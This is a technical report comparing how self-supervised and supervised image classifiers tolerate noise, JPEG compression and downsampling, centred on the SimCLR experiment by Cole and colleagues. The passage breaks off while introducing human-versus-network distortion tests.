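# Robustness of self-supervised and supervised image classifiers to noise and to loss of fine detail

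## Background: two ways of training, two kinds of image damage

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. Most of the network is a feature extractor, which turns the pixel values into a list of numbers called features, and a small final layer maps the features to a category. Engineers can train the extractor on images labelled by people (supervised learning) or on unlabelled images (self-supervised learning). Robustness is how well a classifier maintains its accuracy when the images get worse, for instance grainy, blurred or low in resolution.

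Researchers have compared the robustness of self-supervised and supervised networks many times, and their results disagree, partly because their set-ups differ. One study damages the training images and another the test images, and they use different kinds of damage and different scores.

### Learning with labels and without

A supervised network outputs a probability for every category. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the human label. The usual training set is ImageNet, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Engineers also apply augmentations, random alterations that differ each time an image is used in training. Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, used only random crops and left-right flips for their supervised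 networks, a common minimal recipe.

Self-supervised learning takes its training target from the images themselves. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) write that labels define in advance what is informative in an image, whereas self-supervised methods define what is uninformative. The designer specifies what is uninformative mostly by choosing augmentations. For example, if the network must give the same features to two copies of a photograph that differ only in tint, it learns features that don't encode tint.

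Contrastive learning applies this idea directly. The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. Training goes in batches of *N* images. The program makes two views of each image by cropping a random region, stretching it back to full size, distorting the colours and applying a random blur, so a batch yields 2*N* views. An encoder turns each view into features *h*, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns *h* into a shorter vector *z*. For two views *i* and *j* of the same image the loss is

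$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, and the sum runs over the other 2*N* − 1 views in the batch. The fraction is the probability of picking view *i*'s true partner from these candidates. The loss therefore has the same form as the supervised one, with the other view of the same photograph in place of the correct label. At the default batch size of 4,096, each view has one partner and 8,190 wrong candidates, or negatives. The constant τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss separates similar candidates from dissimilar ones. At τ = 0.1, raising a candidate's cosine similarity by 0.1 multiplies its weight in the sum by about 2.7. After training, the engineer discards the projection head and keeps *h* as the features.

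The augmentations matter greatly here. With cropping alone, a network can pair crops of the same photograph by matching their colour histograms, which tend to be similar. Colour distortion prevents this. When Chen and colleagues raised its strength from one eighth to full, SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, while a supervised network's fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. Engineers therefore give the two kinds of network different augmentations, so a comparison of published models is partly a comparison of augmentations. These also vary within one method. Cole and colleagues, for instance, trained SimCLR without the blur, which otherwise exposes a network to some loss of detail during training.

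Some later methods don't use negatives. BYOL, SimSiam and DINO train a network so that its output for one view of an image predicts the output for another view, and details of their design prevent the network from giving every image the same feature vector. DINO, introduced by Caron, Touvron and colleagues in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), has a "student" network and a "teacher" network whose weights are a running average of the student's. The student receives large and small crops while the teacher receives only large ones, and training moves the student's output towards the teacher's. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) counts all three methods as contrastive because they also learn from agreement between views. The rest of this report uses "contrastive" in that wide sense.

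Masked image modelling has a different target, namely missing pixels. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, cut an image into a grid of patches, typically 14 by 14, and remove 75% of them at random. The encoder processes the 49 patches that remain. A small decoder then takes their features, together with placeholders for the gaps, and predicts the pixel values in the missing patches. If *M* is the set of masked patches, the loss is the squared error over those patches only:

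$$L = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{p\in M}\lVert \hat{x}_p - x_p\rVert^2$$

The masked autoencoder (MAE) hides a large share of each image's patches because neighbouring parts of an image are so alike. If only a few patches were hidden, the network could fill in each one by extending the lines and textures around it. MAE needs much less augmentation than SimCLR, and colour distortion slightly lowered its accuracy.

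### Scoring frozen features

A self-supervised network doesn't assign images to categories, so a researcher has to add a classifier before measuring accuracy. The two most common types of classifier leave the network frozen, meaning its weights no longer change.

A linear probe is a single linear layer trained with labels on top of the frozen features. It computes a score *w_c* · *h* + *b_c* for each category *c* and picks the category with the highest score. Its accuracy on held-out images measures how well flat boundaries separate the categories in feature space. The SimCLR figures above come from linear probes. The practice has changed little. Cole and colleagues trained their probes for 90 passes through the labelled data, and *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) used 100.

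Nearest-neighbour scoring requires no training. The program stores the features of every labelled training image, finds the *k* stored vectors most similar to those of the test image, and predicts its label by a vote among them. In the weighted version, which *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) describes, each neighbour's vote is proportional to exp(sim/0.07), where sim is its similarity to the test image, so close neighbours count for much more than distant ones. Caron and colleagues adopted this score because linear-probe accuracy varied a lot with settings such as the learning rate. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (2024) suggests that it may be the most direct way to evaluate learned features, and the one that needs the least computation.

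Linear probes and nearest neighbours can give the same network quite different scores, and can rank two methods differently even on undamaged images. In tests by Caron and colleagues, a SimCLR network scored 69.1% with a linear probe and 60.7% with nearest neighbours. On a small vision transformer, the contrastive method MoCo v2 beat BYOL with the probe (72.7% to 71.4%) but lost to it with nearest neighbours (64.4% to 66.6%).

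Full fine-tuning is the most complex of the three standard evaluations, according to *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023). It lets all the weights change during the labelled training, so it measures how useful the features are as a starting point. The choice of evaluation matters a lot for masked image modelling. In experiments by He and colleagues, a large MAE network scored 73.5% with a linear probe and 84.9% after fine-tuning. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that contrastive networks generally do better on linear probes and masked ones after fine-tuning, at least when the networks are large.

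Robustness needs a measure of its own, because the networks start from different accuracies on clean images. The relative drop is the accuracy lost under corruption divided by the accuracy on clean images:

$$\Delta = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Dividing the drop in accuracy by the clean accuracy can change which network looks more robust. Suppose a supervised network falls from 76% to 57% and a contrastive one falls from 64% to 46%. These figures are invented, though the starting points are realistic. The supervised network loses 19 points and the contrastive one 18, so the contrastive network looks slightly more robust in points. The relative drops are 25% and 28%, so the supervised network looks more robust by that measure. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* reports relative drops,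 while Cole and colleagues report points lost from each method's own clean score.

### Damage before training and damage after it

Pretraining corruption is damage to the images from which a network learns its features. Cole and colleagues damaged every image in the ImageNet training set, pretrained on the damaged copies, and then trained and tested a linear probe on the clean images. Their experiment measures how well features learned from damaged images work on clean ones. They damaged each image only once, so random specks stay in the same place throughout training, and two SimCLR views contain the same specks wherever their crops overlap. Noise used as an augmentation would put new specks in each view.

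Test-time corruption leaves the training images clean and damages only the images that the trained model has to classify. Most robustness benchmarks work this way, including ImageNet-C, a standard collection of damaged ImageNet photographs with a summary score called mean corruption error. These benchmarks test whether features learned from clean images stay stable on damaged ones.

Engineers commonly pretrain a network on one dataset and then adapt it to another task, so images can be damaged at either stage. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* therefore tested both. The same training method can give different results in the two experiments. A researcher can also pretrain and test on images with the same damage, which removes the mismatch between training and test but not the loss of information.

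### Spatial frequency

Noise and low resolution both affect fine detail, and the Fourier transform gives "fine" an exact meaning. It rewrites an image as a sum of waves of brightness. For a grey image *N* pixels wide and high, with values *x*(*m*, *n*),

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (um+vn)/N}$$

Each *F*(*u*, *v*) gives the strength and position of one wave, which goes through *u* cycles along one side of the image and *v* along the other. The wave's spatial frequency is *f* = √(*u*² + *v*²), in cycles per image, and its power is |*F*(*u*, *v*)|². A bright sky over dark ground has most of its power at low frequencies. Fur, gravel and small print have a lot of power at high frequencies, and sharp edges have power at all frequencies.

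In photographs of the everyday world, the power of a wave of spatial frequency *f* falls roughly as 1/*f*². According to *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025), this scaling was first reported in 1987, and one explanation is that such pictures are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) measured a slope close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. The exponent is not exactly 2. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) discusses a well-known set of images in which it differs from 2 by 0.19. The difference barely changed (to 0.20) when the vision scientist Daniel Ruderman converted the same grey images to pure black and white.

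Under the 1/*f*² rule, doubling the frequency cuts the power of a wave to a quarter. High frequencies are more numerous, though. The number of waves near frequency *f* grows in proportion to *f*, so the total power between *f* and 2*f* is

$$\int_f^{2f} \frac{A}{r^2}\,2\pi r\,dr = 2\pi A \ln 2$$

which is the same for every *f*, with *A* a constant for the image's overall contrast. Each individual wave of fine detail is weak, but the band from 50 to 100 cycles holds as much power in total as the band from 5 to 10.

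### Salt-and-pepper noise

Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen pixel values to black or white. With values on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a corruption probability *p*,

$$x' = \begin{cases} x & \text{with probability } 1-p\\ 0 & \text{with probability } p/2\\ 1 & \text{with probability } p/2\end{cases}$$

Cole and colleagues used *p* = 0.01 and drew separately for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the noise affects about 1,505 of them. A pixel stays unchanged only if all three of its channels do, which happens with probability 0.99³ ≈ 0.970, so about 3% of the pixels, or roughly 1,490, change. Nearly all of these change in only one channel, so the specks look coloured on a grey surface.

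If the image is a uniform mid-grey of 0.5, the noise changes each value it hits by exactly 0.5. The mean squared error is then 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, and its square root, the root-mean-square error, is 0.05. Brightening the whole image by 0.05 would give the same root-mean-square error and would be hard to notice, whereas the noise concentrates all of the error in one value in a hundred.

The noise is spread about evenly over all frequencies, and the reason is that each pixel's error is independent of its neighbours'. Write *e*(*m*, *n*) for the error in one channel of the grey image. Its mean is zero and its variance is σ² = *p*/4. The expected power of its Fourier transform *E*(*u*, *v*) is a double sum over pairs of pixels. For two different pixels the expected product of the errors is zero, so those terms vanish. For a pixel paired with itself the wave factor is 1 and the term is σ². Hence

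$$\mathbb{E}\,|E(u,v)|^2 = N^2\sigma^2$$

and neither *u* nor *v* appears in the result. On an ordinary photograph there is one small addition: the noise pulls each value towards mid-grey by a fraction *p* on average, which amounts to a 1% loss of contrast. Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to every pixel, is flat for the same reason, as Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) note in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. They also point out that this makes it a high-frequency corruption relative to natural images, whose own power sits mostly at the low end.

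Noise with equal power at every frequency swamps an image's highest frequencies first, because the image's own power falls as frequency rises. For example, suppose a grey image 224 pixels wide follows the 1/*f*² rule exactly and its brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25, a plausible value for a photograph with good contrast. With 1% noise, the image's power is about 30,000 times the noise's at one cycle per image, about 300 times at ten cycles, and only about 2.4 times at 112 cycles, the finest horizontal or vertical wave the grid can hold. With 10% noise, the two are equal at about 56 cycles, and the noise is stronger than the image at all higher frequencies. The 1% noise that Cole and colleagues chose therefore badly degrades the finest detail but doesn't erase it.

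### Downsampling and aliasing

Downsampling reduces an image to fewer pixels. In robustness experiments, researchers usually enlarge the result to the original size, so that objects keep their size and only the detail changes. Cole and colleagues first resized each image so that its shorter side was 256 pixels, then shrank it by a factor of two or four and enlarged it by the same factor.

The Nyquist limit determines how much detail a smaller grid can hold. A row of *N* pixels can represent waves of at most *N*/2 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light pixel and one dark one. The limit is 112 cycles for 224 pixels, 56 cycles for 112 pixels and 28 cycles for 56 pixels. The frequencies of an image fill a square, with *u* along one side and *v* along the other, so halving the resolution keeps a quarter of the frequency plane and quartering the resolution keeps a sixteenth.

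The loss of power is much smaller than the loss of area. In the 1/*f*² image from the noise example, a clean halving removes three quarters of the waves but only about 13% of the variance in brightness. A clean quartering removes about 26% of the variance.

A clean reduction first filters out every wave above the new limit. If the program skips this step, those waves turn into false coarse patterns, which is called aliasing. For example, suppose a row of eight pixels contains a wave of three cycles and is reduced to four pixels. Four pixels can carry at most two cycles, so a correct reduction would remove the wave and leave flat grey. Nearest-neighbour reduction keeps one pixel of each pair, here the first, while averaging replaces each pair with its mean.

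| Row | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Original, eight pixels | 1.00, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85, 0.00, 0.85, 0.50, 0.15 |
| Nearest neighbour, four pixels | 1.00, 0.50, 0.00, 0.50 |
| Averaging, four pixels | 0.57, 0.68, 0.43, 0.32 |
| Filtering first, four pixels | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

The nearest-neighbour row goes from white to black and back, a single broad wave at full strength that the original did not contain. Keeping the second pixel of each pair instead gives 0.15, 0.85, 0.85, 0.15, which is the same false wave in another position. Averaging is a crude filter, but it reduces the false wave to about 38% of full strength.

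Cole and colleagues used nearest-neighbour interpolation both to shrink and to enlarge images, according to their implementation notes. Their downsampled images therefore lacked fine detail but also contained aliased patterns and blocky edges from repeated pixels, so any resulting loss in accuracy may not be due entirely to missing detail.

### The puzzle

Salt-and-pepper noise and downsampling both do the most damage at high frequencies. Noise adds false fine detail but leaves most of the true detail in place, while downsampling removes true detail. A network might tolerate one and not the other. If its features depend on fine texture, it could perhaps still learn them from noisy images, because the specks differ from image to image while the texture recurs. It could not learn them from images that no longer contain the texture.

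Cole and colleagues found that SimCLR's features suffered far more from downsampled training images than from noisy ones. They had some reason to expect SimCLR to cope better with downsampling, because it already trains on soft, enlarged pictures. Its random crops can cover as little as 8% of an image, and a square crop of that size from a 256-pixel image is only about 72 pixels wide before the program stretches it to 224. The researchers tentatively suggest that downsampling destroys texture, which convolutional networks are known to rely on heavily (texture bias).

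However, the two kinds of damage differed in strength. On the illustrative 1/*f*² image, 1% noise gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.056, while even a clean halving of the resolution gives about 0.09 and a clean quartering about 0.13. That difference might account for part of the gap between the effects of noise and downsampling, but it does not explain why the same downsampled images harmed a supervised network so much less.

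## The view that contrastive learning tolerates noise but needs fine detail

According to one view, contrastive learning tolerates noise in its training images but needs their fine detail. A contrastive network learns nearly the same features from grainy photographs as from ordinary ones, but much worse features from low-resolution photographs. A supervised network tolerates both fairly well. The evidence comes mostly from the experiment that raised the puzzle above. Cole and colleagues released their paper on it in May 2021 and revised the paper in April 2022 for CVPR, a large computer vision conference.

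The researchers ran the experiment because poor images are common in some fields, such as medical imaging and wildlife monitoring with automatic camera traps. An engineer in such a field may have many unlabelled images that all have the same defect. If the view is right, SimCLR is a reasonable way to learn from grainy images but a bad way to learn from low-resolution ones, at least when the finished network has to work on sharp images.

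### The experiment

Cole and colleagues used a ResNet-50 throughout, a convolutional network with 50 layers, most of which slide small filters across the image to detect local patterns. They made five damaged copies of the ImageNet training set. On each copy, and on the clean images, they pretrained one network with SimCLR and another with labels. They then scored every network with a linear probe on clean images.

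One of the five copies had 1% salt-and-pepper noise. Another was saved as JPEGs at quality 10, which is low enough to leave obvious blocks and smears (75 is a common setting). Two more were downsampled, one to half the resolution and one to a quarter. The fifth, a control, had only the preliminary resizing to 256 pixels. The researchers needed that step because ImageNet photographs vary in size, and shrinking them all by the same factor removes more of the visible detail from small ones.

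The SimCLR networks trained for 1,000 passes through the data in batches of 4,096, with random crops, flips and full-strength colour distortion. The supervised networks trained for 90 passes in batches of 512, with crops and flips only. The researchers mostly kept Chen and colleagues' published settings for SimCLR because retuning them would have been too expensive for most users. They acknowledge that these settings may not give the best possible accuracy.

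### Results

The first version of the paper lists the accuracies exactly. The losses below are percentage points from each method's clean score.

| Pretraining images | Supervised accuracy | SimCLR accuracy | Supervised loss | SimCLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.1% | 64.7% | – | – |
| Resized to 256 pixels | 70.7% | 63.2% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 1% | 70.2% | 61.8% | 0.9 | 2.9 |
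| JPEG, quality 10 | 66.8% | 58.7% | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Downsampled 2x | 68.9% | 49.3% | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| Downsampled 4x | 64.6% | 30.6% | 6.5 | 34.1 |

SimCLR lost more than the supervised network under every kind of damage, including noise, so it "tolerates" noise only in comparison with downsampling. Its relative loss was 4.5% under noise and 53% under 4x downsampling, compared with 1.3% and 9% for the supervised network. Only a small part of the loss from downsampling comes from the initial resizing. Measured from the resized images, SimCLR still lost 13.9 and 32.6 points, and the supervised network lost 1.8 and 6.1.

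In the same paper, SimCLR features learned from 100,000 clean ImageNet photographs reached 52.2% accuracy, so halving the resolution of all 1.3 million photographs did more harm than discarding over nine tenths of them. Features learned from a million clean satellite images, which look very different from ImageNet photographs, scored 37.2% on ImageNet, higher than features learned from ImageNet's own photographs at a quarter of their resolution.

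Cole and colleagues report a single score for each network, without error bars. With ImageNet's usual 50,000 test images, the sampling error of a score is about 0.2 points, so the supervised network's 0.4-point loss from resizing could be mostly chance, but the losses from downsampling are far too large to be.

One weakness of comparing noise with downsampling is that the noise was milder. Comparing JPEG compression with 2x downsampling partly avoids this problem. The supervised network lost 4.3 points from JPEG and 2.2 from downsampling, while SimCLR lost 6.0 from JPEG and 15.4 from downsampling. If one kind of damage were simply more severe, it should have hurt both networks more than the other kind did. Cole and colleagues remark on the supervised network's result but don't draw this inference. The difference between the two networks is perhaps the best reason to think that SimCLR, at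 least as they trained it, has some specific difficulty with downsampled images.

### The texture explanation

Cole and colleagues suggest that downsampling destroys texture, but this alone doesn't explain why SimCLR's performance fell more than the supervised network's, since both networks were convolutional. They add that texture may be especially helpful for the contrastive task, but did not test this.

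The details of SimCLR allow a stronger version of the argument than the paper gives. SimCLR has to pick out a crop's partner from among 8,190 crops of other photographs. One crop might contain a dog's head and the partner its flank. The dog's outline can't help match them, because neither crop includes it, and colour is unreliable, because SimCLR distorts it. The texture of the fur is in both crops, and it differs from the textures in most other photographs. Noise at 1% leaves about 97% of the pixels unchanged, so the fur remains recognisable, but downsampling can remove its texture entirely. After 4x downsampling, SimCLR's smallest crops contain only about 18 different pixels in each direction, which are then stretched to 224. Even a crop that covers half of the photograph contains about 45.

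A supervised network has an easier task on such images. The labels group photographs of spaniels together, however blurred they are, so the network can learn from whatever distinguishes spaniels from other categories at low resolution, without having to distinguish one photograph of a spaniel from another. Its accuracy of 64.6% after 4x downsampling, almost exactly what SimCLR achieved with clean images, shows that the downsampled photographs still contain a lot of information about categories.

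Research on texture bias supports part of this argument. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) compared networks trained on random crops with networks trained on centre crops, using four architectures including ResNet-50. Random crops increased texture bias, and raising the minimum crop size reduced it, probably because a small crop often cuts off part of an object, which makes shape a less reliable clue than texture. But Cole and colleagues gave their supervised networks the same random crops as SimCLR, so cropping alone can't explain why only SimCLR did so badly. The explanation works only if matching two crops also depends on texture more than predicting a label does, which the paper doesn't measure.

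*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Most of the self-supervised networks were strongly biased towards texture. SimCLR was less biased than most, choosing the texture category in 58.3% to 61.2% of its decisions, about the same as the supervised network Inception-V3 (60.7%). This is evidence against the view, because one would expect a higher figure if SimCLR needed texture much more than supervised networks do.

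This doesn't refute the explanation, because the cues a network relies on after training on clean images may differ from those it needs to learn at all. Texture is also not the same as fine detail. A zebra's stripes are a texture that can survive 4x downsampling if the zebra fills the photograph. Downsampling removes high frequencies whether they belong to a texture, a thin outline or small print, and the experiment can't show which of these SimCLR needed.

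JPEG compression is a harder case for the texture explanation. Cole and colleagues group it with salt-and-pepper noise because both add false high-frequency patterns, but JPEG also discards fine detail, and a lot of it at quality 10. JPEG divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It then divides each pattern's strength by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number, so a pattern weaker than half a step disappears. For the finest pattern, which looks roughly like a chessboard, the standard table at quality 10 gives a step of 255, the largest the basic format allows. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, this pattern is kept only if it swings by at least about 32 levels either way. Its typical swing in the 1/*f*² example above is only about 4 levels. On this estimate, most of the finest detail disappears except at strong edges and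 in high-contrast textures.

SimCLR lost only 6.0 points from JPEG compression, so it evidently doesn't need all the fine detail in an image. It may still need the stronger fine patterns, which JPEG keeps but downsampling removes along with the weak ones. The order of operations may also have differed. The implementation notes mention first resizing to 256 pixels only for the downsampled images, so the researchers probably applied JPEG and noise at the original size. Many ImageNet photographs are much larger than 256 pixels, and shrinking a large crop of one to 224 pixels discards the finest detail anyway, so what JPEG removed may not matter much.

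The results for mild resizing also suggest that removing some detail can help. Resizing the ImageNet photographs to 256 pixels before SimCLR pretraining lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on ImageNet and by 1.7 on Places365, a dataset of scenes. But it raised accuracy from 38.0% to 39.4% on iNat21, a dataset of 10,000 species, even though fine detail ought to be especially useful for telling similar species apart. The texture explanation wouldn't have predicted this gain, but the gain is weak evidence against it because it is small and comes from one network.

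### Resolution in training and at test

SimCLR's poor results might also come from a mismatch between training and test images. The downsampled networks learned from soft or blocky images but then had to produce features for sharp ones. They may have learned features that work well on low-resolution images but not on clean ones.

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, analysed a related mismatch that affects ordinary supervised training. It arises because programs usually prepare training images and test images differently. In training, the program takes a random crop and stretches or shrinks it to 224 pixels. At test, it resizes the whole photograph to about 256 pixels and takes the central 224. Suppose a dog is 100 pixels tall in a photograph 256 pixels square. At test it is still 100 pixels tall. In a training crop half as wide as the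 photograph, it is 100 × 224/128 = 175 pixels tall, if the crop contains all of it. In general, for a square photograph,

$$\frac{r_{\text{test}}}{r_{\text{train}}} = \sigma\,\frac{K_{\text{image}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

where *r* is the object's size in pixels, σ is the width of the training crop as a fraction of the photograph's width, *K*_image is the size of the resized test photograph (256) and *K*_train is the size of the training crop after resizing (224). With the standard random crops, σ ranges from 0.28 to 1, and the ratio averages about 0.8. Objects therefore look about a fifth smaller at test than in training.

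This lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50 that Touvron and colleagues trained on 224-pixel crops was 77.0% accurate when tested at 224 pixels and 78.4% at 288, where objects looked closer to their training size. Its accuracy was 76.6% at 448 pixels, 65.4% at 128 and 29.4% at 64.

Changing the size of the test image also changes the feature values inside the network. A ResNet-50 averages each feature over a grid of positions before the final classifier. The grid is 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel image but only 2 by 2 for a 64-pixel image. Averages over so few positions are more extreme. The share that are exactly zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 from 1.2% to 11.9%. The classifier was not trained on such values, so Touvron and colleagues briefly retrained the end of the network at the test resolution. Retraining just the classifier raised accuracy to 78.9%. Adjusting the augmentation and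 also retraining the last batch normalisation layer, which rescales features using averages recorded in training, raised it to 79.0%. They also trained a network on 128-pixel crops and retrained the same final layers at 224 pixels. It reached 77.1%, slightly more than the network trained at 224 pixels from the start.

Cole and colleagues discuss this work and allow that a resolution mismatch may explain part of their losses. However, they argue that the main effect is different, because shrinking a photograph and enlarging it again leaves every object at its original size. They are right about object size. The mismatch in the formula is the same for the clean and the downsampled training images, so it can't explain a difference between them. The grid at the end of the network is also the same size for both.

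The images still differ in sharpness, but the researchers point out that supervised pretraining faces the same change from low-resolution to clean images and loses only 2.2 and 6.5 points. They conclude that the features SimCLR learned are themselves deficient.

Touvron and colleagues' findings give this answer some support. Training a linear probe on clean images amounts to retraining the classifier, so Cole and colleagues' method already included the step that recovered most of the accuracy in the earlier work. But Touvron and colleagues also found that adjusting batch normalisation matters more as the gap between training and test resolution grows, and a probe on a frozen network leaves those layers as they were after pretraining on damaged images. And all of this evidence comes from supervised networks.

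The answer's weak point is its assumption that the change to sharp images is equally hard for both networks. The supervised results show that a network can make this change without losing much accuracy, but SimCLR trained for far longer and with a different target, so it may have lost more. Cole and colleagues report probes on clean images only, and could have checked the assumption by training and testing probes on downsampled images as well. If SimCLR's accuracy had recovered to near 60%, its features would have been good for low-resolution images and the mismatch would be to blame, whereas if it had stayed near 30%, the features would have been poor on any images.

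### Nearest-neighbour or bicubic shrinking

It's also uncertain what the downsampled images looked like. The implementation notes describe nearest-neighbour interpolation as the default in PIL, a Python imaging library. But Pillow, the maintained version of PIL, changed that default to bicubic 16 months before the first version of the paper, according to its release notes for *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)*. Either the researchers used an older release, or their images were bicubic and the implementation notes are wrong.

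Bicubic resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the pixels around it, which removes most of the detail that the smaller grid can't hold and leaves a soft picture. Nearest-neighbour resizing leaves aliased patterns and a block edge every two or four pixels. Shrinking and enlarging the example row of eight pixels above with nearest-neighbour resizing gives 1.00, 1.00, 0.50, 0.50, 0.00, 0.00, 0.50, 0.50, a root-mean-square error of 0.46. Replacing the wave with flat grey, as a clean reduction would, gives an error of 0.35.

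If the images were resized with bicubic interpolation, the experiment is a fairly clean test of lost detail, and SimCLR's results are good evidence that it needs that detail. If they were resized with nearest-neighbour interpolation, SimCLR trained on images full of false edges and false coarse patterns that the clean test images didn't contain. Its drop in accuracy might then come as much from learning to use the false patterns as from the missing texture. The supervised network saw the same images, so this explanation also requires the false patterns to affect SimCLR more than the supervised network. Repeating the 2x and 4x runs with both resizing methods would settle the question.

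### Differences in the training recipes

The two kinds of network had different training recipes, so some of the gap between them may come from differences such as colour distortion rather than from labels. Downsampling removes fine detail but barely changes the colours of large areas. A supervised network trained without colour distortion can learn that a fire engine is usually red, and this cue works just as well at a quarter of the resolution. SimCLR's augmentations prevent it from relying on colour in this way, so it has fewer cues left when fine detail disappears. Cole and colleagues don't consider this possibility. Training the supervised network on the downsampled images with SimCLR's augmentations would test it.

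The researchers also left Gaussian blur out of SimCLR's augmentations, because Chen and colleagues had found that it adds only about one point of accuracy on clean ImageNet images. With blur, SimCLR often has to match a sharper view of a photograph to a softer one, which encourages features that don't change with sharpness. Such features would probably carry over better from downsampled training images to clean test images and depend less on the finest texture. The large loss from downsampling may therefore be partly specific to SimCLR without blur. But the supervised networks also trained without blur, so its absence would have to matter more for SimCLR.

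SimCLR also trained for longer. With 1,000 passes and two views per image, it processed each photograph 2,000 times, against 90 times in supervised training, so it had about 22 times as many opportunities to adapt to the peculiarities of the damaged images. Elsewhere, Cole and colleagues mention earlier work in which supervised networks that began training on distorted images could not recover when they continued on undistorted ones. Cole and colleagues didn't vary the length of training, so their results don't show whether longer training on damaged images makes the features worse for clean ones.

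The noise experiment kept the specks in each photograph fixed, which may have made SimCLR look less tolerant of noise than it is. If two crops have a quarter of a 256-pixel-square photograph in common, they share nearly 500 specks in an arrangement that no other photograph in the batch has. Cropping changes the pattern's scale and position, and colour distortion changes its brightness, but a network could still learn to match crops partly by their specks. Features that detect specks are useless for recognising objects in clean images. SimCLR lost only 2.9 points, so it can't have relied on the specks very much, but doing so could account for some of that loss. Drawing new noise for each view would rule this out. A supervised network could also memorise the specks, but they carry no information about the category of a new photograph.

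In a later experiment, Van Assel and colleagues trained SimCLR and a supervised network with the same augmentations on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with each corruption applied at five strengths. SimCLR's accuracy still fell much more steeply as the corruption grew stronger. Under fog and frost, for example, the supervised network stayed fairly stable, while self-supervised accuracy could drop from about 80% to about 40%. A gap of this kind can therefore arise without different augmentations. But fog and frost are very different from downsampling, and CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap in the ImageNet experiment would remain with matched augmentations.

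### Limits and later tests

Cole and colleagues note that they tested only SimCLR, which they consider representative of contrastive methods, and only classification. They say that other researchers should check the results on newer self-supervised methods, and that tasks such as finding objects in an image need separate work. The corruption experiment used only ImageNet, although the rest of the paper covers four datasets.

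No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer method and the same kinds of damage. Van Assel and colleagues come closest. They also ran DINO, BYOL and MAE on corrupted images from a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and concluded that self-supervised accuracy deteriorates quickly under corruption unless the engineer adapts the augmentations to it. If that holds for downsampling, a SimCLR recipe with suitable blur might do much better than the one Cole and colleagues used. The need for fine detail would then come more from the choice of augmentations than from contrastive learning in general.

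Two other papers studied damaged pretraining images but did not test low resolution in this way. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* also found contrastive learning more vulnerable than supervised learning when damage changed pixel intensities or shuffled patches of the image. *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a successor to DINO, is sensitive to noisy pretraining data, especially with small datasets or short training. Cole and colleagues trained for 1,000 passes on 1.3 million images with noise in only 1% of the values, so their finding that SimCLR lost little may not hold for heavier noise or smaller datasets.

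## The view that the training objective makes little difference

Another view is that the training objective makes little difference to robustness. The objective is what a network learns to predict, together with the loss that scores its predictions. If this view is right, a supervised network and a contrastive network trained on the same photographs with the same augmentations should be about equally robust to noise or blur. Any gap in robustness between published models would then come from some other difference between them.

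The main evidence comes from researchers at the University of Tübingen, who had people and networks classify the same distorted pictures. Their paper, *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, compares eight self-supervised networks with 24 supervised ones and with over 130,000 human answers from earlier experiments. Unlike Cole and colleagues, the researchers distorted only the test images.

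### People and networks on the same pictures

The pictures had twelve kinds of distortion, which Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues had tested on people and supervised networks in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018). Some distortions change only the colours or turn the picture on its side. Others lower the contrast, blur the picture (low-pass filtering) or remove everything except fine detail (high-pass filtering). Uniform noise adds a random amount from a fixed range to each pixel, with every amount equally likely.

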